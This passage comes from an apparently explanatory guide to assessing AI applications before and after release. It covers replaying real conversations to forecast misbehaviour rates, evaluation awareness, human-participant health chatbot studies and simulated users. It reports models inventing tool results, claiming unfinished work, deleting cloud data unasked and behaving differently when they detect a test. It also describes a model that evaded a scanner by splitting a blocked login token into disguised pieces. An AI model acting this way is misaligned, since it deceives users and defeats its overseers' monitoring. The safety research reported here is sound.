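4. *Estimate the rates.* The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the instructions for the model grader that detects each one. The share of replies the grader flags is the forecast.
5. *Check the forecast.* After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. It looks at whether the audit missed anything, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were.

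Suppose someone sent the symptom chatbot three messages about a cough and the random draw picks the second. The new version receives the first message, the old version's answer to it and the second message, and writes one reply. The replay must leave out the third message because the person wrote it in response to the old version.

Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments that simulated several turns. This may not carry over to an application that has to ask questions. If version A never asked a vomiting patient about diabetes, version B is replayed on a conversation in which nobody has mentioned it. B may ask at once, but the replay stops before the patient can answer, so it can't show whether B would have reached the right advice.

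The rates also need care because they are per reply, not per conversation. A behaviour that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies would appear in about 350 of every 100,000 conversations if each had ten replies and the replies were independent. Drawing messages at random also gives long conversations more weight than short ones.

### How OpenAI tested the method

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of content that OpenAI disallows, such as hateful text or replies that encourage emotional dependence. The other nine included inventing the results of a web search and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. GPT-5 graded all 20, so its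 errors affect both the forecasts and the rates measured after release.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The second came from hard prompts that OpenAI already used before releases, which were real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. To convert scores on these prompts into rates for ordinary use, the researchers fitted a line for each category (on logarithmic scales) to three earlier models' scores and real rates, then read the GPT-5.4 forecast off that line.

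Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions and scoring rules on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release they made the replay more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcome, but they were finished after the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. After seeing the results, the team also found two data errors, and correcting each one made the simulation look worse.

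### How good the forecasts were

Among the disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, at about 67% to 99% and 29% to 77%. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where every model had scored a perfect zero, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without that category, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. If smaller changes are also counted, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16 of 27.

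The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three models). This is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that correctly identifies the common ones will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the forecast that nothing changes.

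The registered comparison with the no-change forecast used a stricter score, the average loss per reply:

loss = −[q × log p + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted rate and q the real one, and the loss is smallest when they are equal. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was not lower (p-value 0.66). Chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. Frequent behaviours dominate the average loss, and two of them nearly cancelled each other out, as the first two rows below show.

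| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what the model's own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

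Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, where accuracy matters more. It was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Part of this difference comes from how the categories were selected, since a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed. Also, nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

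The simulation did better than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the results. The predictions they registered before the release did not convincingly outperform either alternative (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model does a sum with its browser tool and behaves as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected a sharp fall, but the rate rose threefold. The error for emotional dependence was smaller but more worrying for users, because the simulation predicted a slight fall and the real rate rose about two and a half times.

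The typical error was much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 the forecast would be about 15 or 7. It puts the largest errors at roughly ten times that.

The audit for unknown misbehaviour had only one new behaviour to find, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found it when they ran the audit on a simulated release of that model. For GPT-5.4, they found nothing new in the simulation or in real conversations. They estimated the detection limit at about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit notices any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. Finding one fairly common behaviour in retrospect is weak evidence for that assumption.

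### Where the errors came from

A replay can give a wrong forecast because the imitation environment differs from the live one, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the conversations are then the same as in real use, so any gap between the replayed rate and the real one must come from the environment or from chance. The gap between this replay and a replay of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of the change in traffic.

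Differences between the simulated environment and the live product caused most of the large errors. With a perfect imitation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from the live product's, and they have since changed it. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask next month. However, the two kinds of error were sometimes in opposite directions, so fixing one could make some forecasts worse until the developer deals with the other.

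The period from which conversations are drawn still matters. For many categories, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI also updated system prompts during that time. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from a long period and concluded that using the most recent weeks might have been better.

The forecasts also cover only some of the traffic. The sample includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out:

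- Temporary Chats
- conversations by employees and by business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise
- use through the programming interface that other companies' applications run on
- the coding agent Codex, apart from a separate experiment
- every conversation with a file attached

Williams and colleagues say that their rates best represent this filtered subset. For a health application, the omissions could be serious, because the subset excludes people who upload a photograph of a rash or a page of blood results, and presumably many who don't want a record of what they asked.

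### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A model is also less likely to recognise a test that replays real conversations than one that uses written test cases. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves more carefully when its input looks like a test, its results will not hold in ordinary use, and adding test cases will not remove the error. OpenAI researchers wrote in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of tests of models' behaviour.

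Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. Second, they searched the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it replies) for explicit statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Third, they searched for what OpenAI calls metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the answer.

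| GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning states that it is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The detector labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. On all three measures, the replay was within a factor of 2.6 of real use. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on format, such as an exam-style question or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled as tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

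A model may behave the same way in a test even if a detector can identify it as a test. The detector was asked directly, while the model under test was working on a task, and in most ordinary tests its reasoning never mentioned being tested. When the reasoning did mention it, a second model judged that it affected the decision more often in the alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

The same cues are common in tests of consumer applications. For example, a test patient may describe every symptom in perfect order and then ask for a letter from A to D, which a real person with a stomach ache is unlikely to do. An assessor can easily check for this by mixing the test transcripts with real conversations and asking a model to tell them apart. If the model nearly always succeeds, the test messages need rewriting, and until then the results are weaker evidence about ordinary use.

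### Agents that use tools

Replaying a chat requires little more than the text. An agent that works on a computer, however, may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other systems, and those files and systems will have changed by the time of the replay. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk the damage that the test is meant to prevent.

OpenAI's solution is to have another LLM simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. The original run helps partly because it records unexpected failures, such as a dropped connection, which often set off misbehaviour. A judge model then saw one real and one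 simulated run and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 was replayed on its own tasks, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real runs.

The best-documented use since then is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. Comparing two models under the same simulated conditions is a safer use of the method than predicting a real rate, because errors that affect both models equally cancel out.

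Evaluation awareness was a bigger problem this time. Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of the replayed runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The judge picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, so the imitation was less convincing than in the June study. OpenAI considers the judge's result more informative than the awareness rates because the original traffic came from several models. It also reports that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost equally common in replay and in real use. When OpenAI removed every task on which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this check misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

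In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi argues that Astra was often aware of tests without saying so. The post quotes OpenAI as saying that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness. If the trend continues, the close match of June 2026 will become a poor guide to how well models can tell replays from real conversations.

In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter offered a more mundane explanation for some of the numbers. The commenter wrote that models voice suspicion when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in real use as well as in replay. If so, a chat replay that does not simulate tools will show slightly less awareness than real use, because fewer things go wrong in it.

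Replaying one reply at a time is also poorly suited to agents that run for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model whose misbehaviour the company's existing tests had missed. When a scanner blocked an attempt to use a login token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, and each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on such incidents, and replayed some of them to check its new monitoring. OpenAI does not say whether the tests that missed the misbehaviour had included a deployment simulation, but replaying conversations with older, less persistent models would probably not have brought it out.

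### Public conversations as a substitute for private logs

Only OpenAI has the logs, so outsiders cannot repeat the main study. Williams and colleagues therefore also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their anonymised chats released. The researchers drew 100,000 conversations, replaced the final reply in each with one from a newer model, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with those in real use.

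Forecasts made by replaying WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful for telling common failures from rare ones, but too imprecise for checking a limit such as "fewer than 5% of emergencies".

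*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the range of errors as well as the average, for a slightly larger set of models. 95% of the forecasts were off by no more than a factor of about 11 in either direction. Errors were far larger for the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as promising to continue in the background. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

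A second obstacle for outsiders is that companies rarely publish their models' full chain of thought. Graders need it to judge several of the categories; for example, they can hardly tell whether a model concealed its uncertainty without seeing whether it was uncertain. Sheahan and Carroll found that without the reasoning, the average error on the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

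Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs of models. One explanation is that a model's behaviour in ordinary chats gives some indication of its dangerous behaviour. Another, which Sheahan and Carroll also offer, is that both methods mostly measure common faults such as overconfidence. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

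### What smaller developers and outside assessors can copy

The basic method needs no special infrastructure. Small developers change their system prompts or documents more often than their models, and a replay works for those changes too if it runs the whole application, not just the model. During a replay, tools that send messages or make bookings should return stored results.

The most useful part to copy is the replay of the old version on its own conversations. Suppose version A of the symptom chatbot is live and the developer wants to know how often version B would send people to urgent care needlessly. It draws 20,000 recent conversations and takes one reply from each (all figures are illustrative):

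| 20,000 conversations | Needless advice to seek urgent care |
|---|---|
| Version A, original replies | 240 (1.2%) |
| Version A, replayed | 300 (1.5%) |
| Version B, replayed | 1,240 (6.2%) |

Version A gives this advice a quarter more often in the replay than it did in reality. Perhaps the replay ran overnight and the chatbot, which has access to the time, responded as if doctors' offices were closed. If the replay inflates version B's rate in the same proportion, B's real rate would be 6.2% × 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or about 5%. The proportion may differ for B, so finding the cause and rerunning the test is better than relying on this correction. With only 2,000 conversations, version A would have given the advice about 24 times in reality and 30 times in the replay, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

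A developer should also record and date its forecast before release, then run the same grader on real conversations afterwards. After a few releases, it will know how large its forecast errors usually are. Until then, it has no reason to expect smaller errors than OpenAI's, and a forecast that a failure will become less common is not enough to justify dropping the other tests for that failure.

A developer without logs can run a small pilot or start from a public collection such as WildChat. It covers general chat, so the maker of a symptom chatbot would have to pick out the health questions. People who know their words will become public also probably ask fewer sensitive questions. An outside assessor who can't see the logs can still ask the developer what traffic it excluded, what happened when it replayed the old version on that version's own conversations, when it made each forecast,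 and what rates it measured after release.

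## Testing with the people who will use it

Replaying conversations shows how an application replies, but not what people do after reading the reply. The user may leave out an important fact, the model may misread what the user wrote, or the user may ignore or misjudge a correct answer. Someone whose headache began within seconds might write only "terrible headache, what can I take?" Even if the chatbot lists a brain bleed among four possible causes, the person may blame tension after a stressful week.

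To find such failures, an assessor has to watch people use the application. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a human interaction evaluation and defines it as an assessment of the process or the outcome of a person engaging with a model. It can be a controlled experiment or an observation of everyday use. People also write prompts and grade answers for ordinary tests, but in a human interaction evaluation they are the subjects. The paper reviews 21 such studies of safety. In most of them, people read a model's output or chatted with it freely, and few looked at people getting help with a task.

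### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a large experiment on health advice. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person at home with symptoms, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they all agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario suggested.

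The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most of them used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and listed the conditions they thought relevant. Their list of conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

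The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using those models did much worse on conditions:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
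| Participant names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The first loss, of about 26 percentage points, happened during the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

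The models made mistakes too. In two chats they focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have asked about.

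The second loss was larger. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of chats, but fewer than 34.5% of participants named one, so about half or more of the correct suggestions did not make it into participants' answers. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per chat on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

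The control group was better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, but this matters less for safety than the choice of care. Scoring on this task favoured long lists of conditions, because wrong guesses carried no penalty, and this may explain part of the gap between the models and the people. The chatbot groups did not differ detectably from the control group in choosing the level of care. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency. With 600 responses per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about eight percentage points or more, so the chatbots could still have caused a modest benefit or harm.

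The participants were also acting from a written description and felt no pain or fear. Real patients know their symptoms better than someone reading about them, but may describe them worse when frightened, so the direction of the error is unclear.

### Exam questions and simulated patients did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They took 236 questions on the same medical conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above the approximate pass mark of 60%, but their scores had little relation to how well participants did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while the participants using it had a success rate below 20%.

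The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, choosing the right level of care in 57.3% of cases and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only two to three points higher on choosing care and no higher on naming conditions. The researchers added these comparisons after registering their plan for the main experiment.

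### What newer models might change

The study ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now obsolete. Newer models know more medicine, but these models already did well when they had the full scenario. Most errors came from the exchange with the user, and Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better benchmark scores will carry over to real users. The 2026 CARE-Bench results give some reason to doubt it, since the newer models tested there usually gave advice when they should have asked for more information.

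Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models by early December. The nearest test with health users, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), compared a chatbot that asks for context with a baseline chatbot. After interviewing 33 people, the researchers ran a randomised, blinded study with 130 to find out which chatbot people preferred and how the conversations differed. Preferences are useful to a designer, but they do not show whether anyone with chest pain would have gone to hospital.

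Other research has the same weakness. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a literature review, found ten studies on symptom assessment and self-care. Most of the evidence came from people's own reports of their views and use of chatbots. The experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's advice mostly measured their intentions, not their behaviour.

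### A field study that found a benefit

An LLM has also helped people at Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint study by Penda and OpenAI of a tool called AI Consult. When a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, the tool sends the record to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a message that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, though they can still disagree with it.

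Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult, and the study covered 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

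However, the physicians judged the records, not the patients' health. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. LLMs that graded the same visits found a larger benefit than the physicians did. GPT-4.1, for example, estimated the reductions at 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment.

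*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reported a larger test of patients' outcomes, funded by the Gates Foundation. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Research assistants phoned the patients after three and 14 days, and a panel of family physicians decided which cases were treatment failures, for example because the patient returned with unresolved symptoms or needed emergency care.

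Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly over the clinics. The adjusted odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes did improve, which supports the earlier finding about the quality of care, but the trial did not show that patients recovered more often.

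### Why the two settings gave different results

GPT-4o was one of the Oxford chatbots and also ran AI Consult, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference, but people used it differently in the two settings. A clinical officer examines the patient, measures vital signs and records the findings in set fields, so GPT-4o receives far more information than a frightened person's first message contains. AI Consult runs automatically and uses colours to show how urgent its advice is, and the clinician has the training to judge that advice.

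Even so, clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. In the 2026 trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. Clinicians used an earlier version of the tool, which they had to open themselves, in only about 60% of visits.

In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians with the automatic version left serious alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians and showed each one how they compared with others, and the benefit grew. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching, and a clinic that installed only the software might see a smaller benefit.

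Training alone does not guarantee a benefit either. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a small randomised pilot in which student teams handled simulated injuries with or without free access to an LLM. Teams with the LLM were no faster or more accurate. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team that used it chose a wrong answer. Observers noted that teams wrote vague prompts and deferred too much to the model, although the researchers did not measure prompt quality.

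### Recruiting participants and choosing a control group

Participants should resemble the application's users, especially in the ways that affect risk. The Oxford study's participants were recruited online to match the UK population, but all had to speak English. For the symptom chatbot, a random sample of 400 users would include only about 60 people who write in a second language, so the assessor should recruit them as a separate stratum.

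Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish absolute risk, the harm that follows from using a model, from marginal risk, the change compared with a human or an existing technology. A test needs a control group to measure marginal risk. Without one, the Oxford study would have shown that most participants using a chatbot chose the wrong level of care, but not that people using a search engine did no better.

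Several comparisons are possible:

- *Usual sources.* Participants use whatever they would use at home. This matches most decisions about releasing a consumer application.
- *The same service without the LLM.* Penda's control clinicians used the same record system with AI Consult switched off. This isolates the effect of the tool.
- *The current version.* Participants use either version A or version B without knowing which. This suits an update, but both versions could be worse than a web search.
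- *A professional.* Participants phone a nurse. This costs more but matters if the application will replace the telephone line.

People's "usual sources" have changed since 2024, when few search engines showed an AI-written summary above the results. Many people now ask a chatbot first, so banning AI from the control group would compare the application with a situation that fewer and fewer users are in. It is better to allow AI and record what each participant used.

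For the symptom chatbot, the assessor should ask every participant before random assignment whether they would normally search the web or phone a nurse. The assessor can then report results separately for the two groups. Asking afterwards would be less reliable, because using the chatbot could change participants' answers.

### What to measure

An outcome can be a reply, a belief, a decision, an action or a change in health. Each is closer to harm than the one before, and harder to measure. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes first-order effects, a system's immediate outputs, from second-order effects, the longer-term results of using it. Benchmarks measure the first-order effects.

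The main outcome for the symptom chatbot should be the level of care the participant chooses after the chat. As in the Oxford study, the assessor should report underestimates and overestimates of urgency separately, because their consequences differ. The transcripts matter as well. With a record of what the participant wrote, what the chatbot recommended and what the participant chose, the assessor can tell which step to fix. An illustrative result for 200 emergencies with version A might be:

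| Stage | Participants remaining |
|---|---|
| Has an emergency scenario | 200 |
| Mentions the decisive symptom | 150 |
| Receives advice to seek emergency care | 140 |
| Chooses emergency care | 105 |

In this example, 50 people never mentioned the decisive symptom, and another 35 chose not to follow correct advice. A better medical model could do little for those 35, but putting the recommendation at the top of the reply might help them.

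User satisfaction is a poor substitute for testing how well people do with the application. In the Oxford study, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical questions, although they were no better at choosing care and were worse at naming conditions.

After release, developers can ask users what they plan to do. The public symptom checker Symptomate does this, and *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* draws on its records of 116,890 completed sessions from January to August 2025. Users chose between a structured questionnaire and a conversational LLM, so differences between the two groups may come from the people rather than the tools. Users also may not do what they planned, so developers should phone some of them, with their consent, a few days later to ask what they did.

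### How many participants

The sample size depends on how large a difference the assessor needs to detect. For two groups of equal size and two proportions, p₁ and p₂, a common formula for the number in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. As an illustration, if 15% of people who search the web about an emergency decide to wait, detecting a fall to 10% among chatbot users requires 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 responses per group. Detecting a fall to 5% requires about 140 per group.

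If each participant completes two emergency scenarios, the two answers will be somewhat correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1.2, so each group needs about 820 responses from 410 people. Participants should also get some harmless scenarios, or they will soon learn that the answer is always the emergency department.

Measuring effects on patients' health takes far more people. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which required 9,000 visits. By the simple formula, with their design effect of 1.5, detecting a smaller fall from 2% to 1.5% would need about 16,000 patients in each group. They cite an estimate that detecting differences in hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients. Most application developers will have to measure decisions and estimate the later steps from other evidence.

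The assessor should also decide in advance what to do with people who drop out. The Oxford team replaced 98 participants because the models did not reply before timing out, which is reasonable in a study of how people use advice. In an assessment of the symptom chatbot, however, a timeout during an emergency is a hazard, and replacing those participants would hide it.

### Protecting the participants

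Bean and colleagues used written scenarios because experiments with invented illnesses carry little physical risk. They obtained approval from a university ethics committee and informed consent from every participant. It is sensible to tell participants the correct answers after a test, because they may otherwise remember a wrong one when they fall ill.

Tests with real patients need more protection. Agweyu and colleagues excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment, and an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the study. A clinician made every decision, whereas no clinician checks a symptom chatbot's reply before the patient reads it. A cautious developer would therefore start with written scenarios, then test the chatbot with patients in a waiting room, where a nurse sees everyone regardless of its advice. Field tests like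 those NIST runs, in which people use the application for their own purposes, would come only after that.

### When simulated users are good enough

Tests with people are slow (the Oxford study needed nearly eight weeks just to collect its data), so many developers have an LLM play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much this changes the results. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, then compared these people with 31 LLM simulators, keeping the agent the same.

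The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulators made its job easier by being polite, giving order numbers and email addresses at once, and rarely complaining. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. To score such differences, Zhou and colleagues used the Dice coefficient:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

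Here M is the simulator's rate of some behaviour and H is the human rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so the similarity is 100 × 30.6 ÷ 64.3, or about 48. An index from 0 to 100 combines many such scores with measures of task success and user ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. A prompt that described how real customers behave made GPT-5-mini more realistic in some respects but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

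Simulated customers also rated the agent more favourably than people did. GPT-5.1 gave it much higher ratings for human-likeness and higher ratings for willingness to use it again. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's exact check successful. Either judgement can be wrong in these cases. For example, a customer can't see the database and may believe the agent made a refund when it didn't.

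The error from simulating users differs between groups of users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. The simulators were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. They overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so an assessor can't correct the result by subtracting a constant. Replacing one simulator with another changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

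Simulators do better at ranking systems on some tasks. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites earlier research, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users ranked assistants in much the same order as people did on maths tutoring and document creation. Testing with several simulators also helps. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers trained assistants on conversations with one simulator and then tested them with people. Tests with simulators not used in training reproduced the gap that appeared with people. A developer who has tuned a system prompt against one simulated patient should therefore test it against others.

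For the symptom chatbot, the choice depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the chatbot crash or contradict itself in long conversations? | Simulated users |
| Does version B ask about diabetes before giving advice? | Simulated users who reveal only what it asks for |
| Has a new system prompt made the chatbot worse? | Several different simulators, then people if the difference is small or concerns emergencies |
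| What share of people with an emergency decide to wait? | People |
| Do people writing in a second language fare worse? | People from that group |

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The assessor should report whether the ranking stays the same. Suppose simulated patients wait in 6% of emergencies after using version A and 3% after using version B, while real people wait in 14% and 12%. Both tests favour version B, but it meets a 5% safety limit only in the simulated test.

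## From a wrong answer to a harmed user

A failure rate describes an application's replies, but end-user risk is about people. An assessor gets from one to the other by multiplying a chain of shares. For the symptom chatbot's first hazard, telling someone with an emergency to wait, the chain is:

people seriously harmed = N × e × f × a × h

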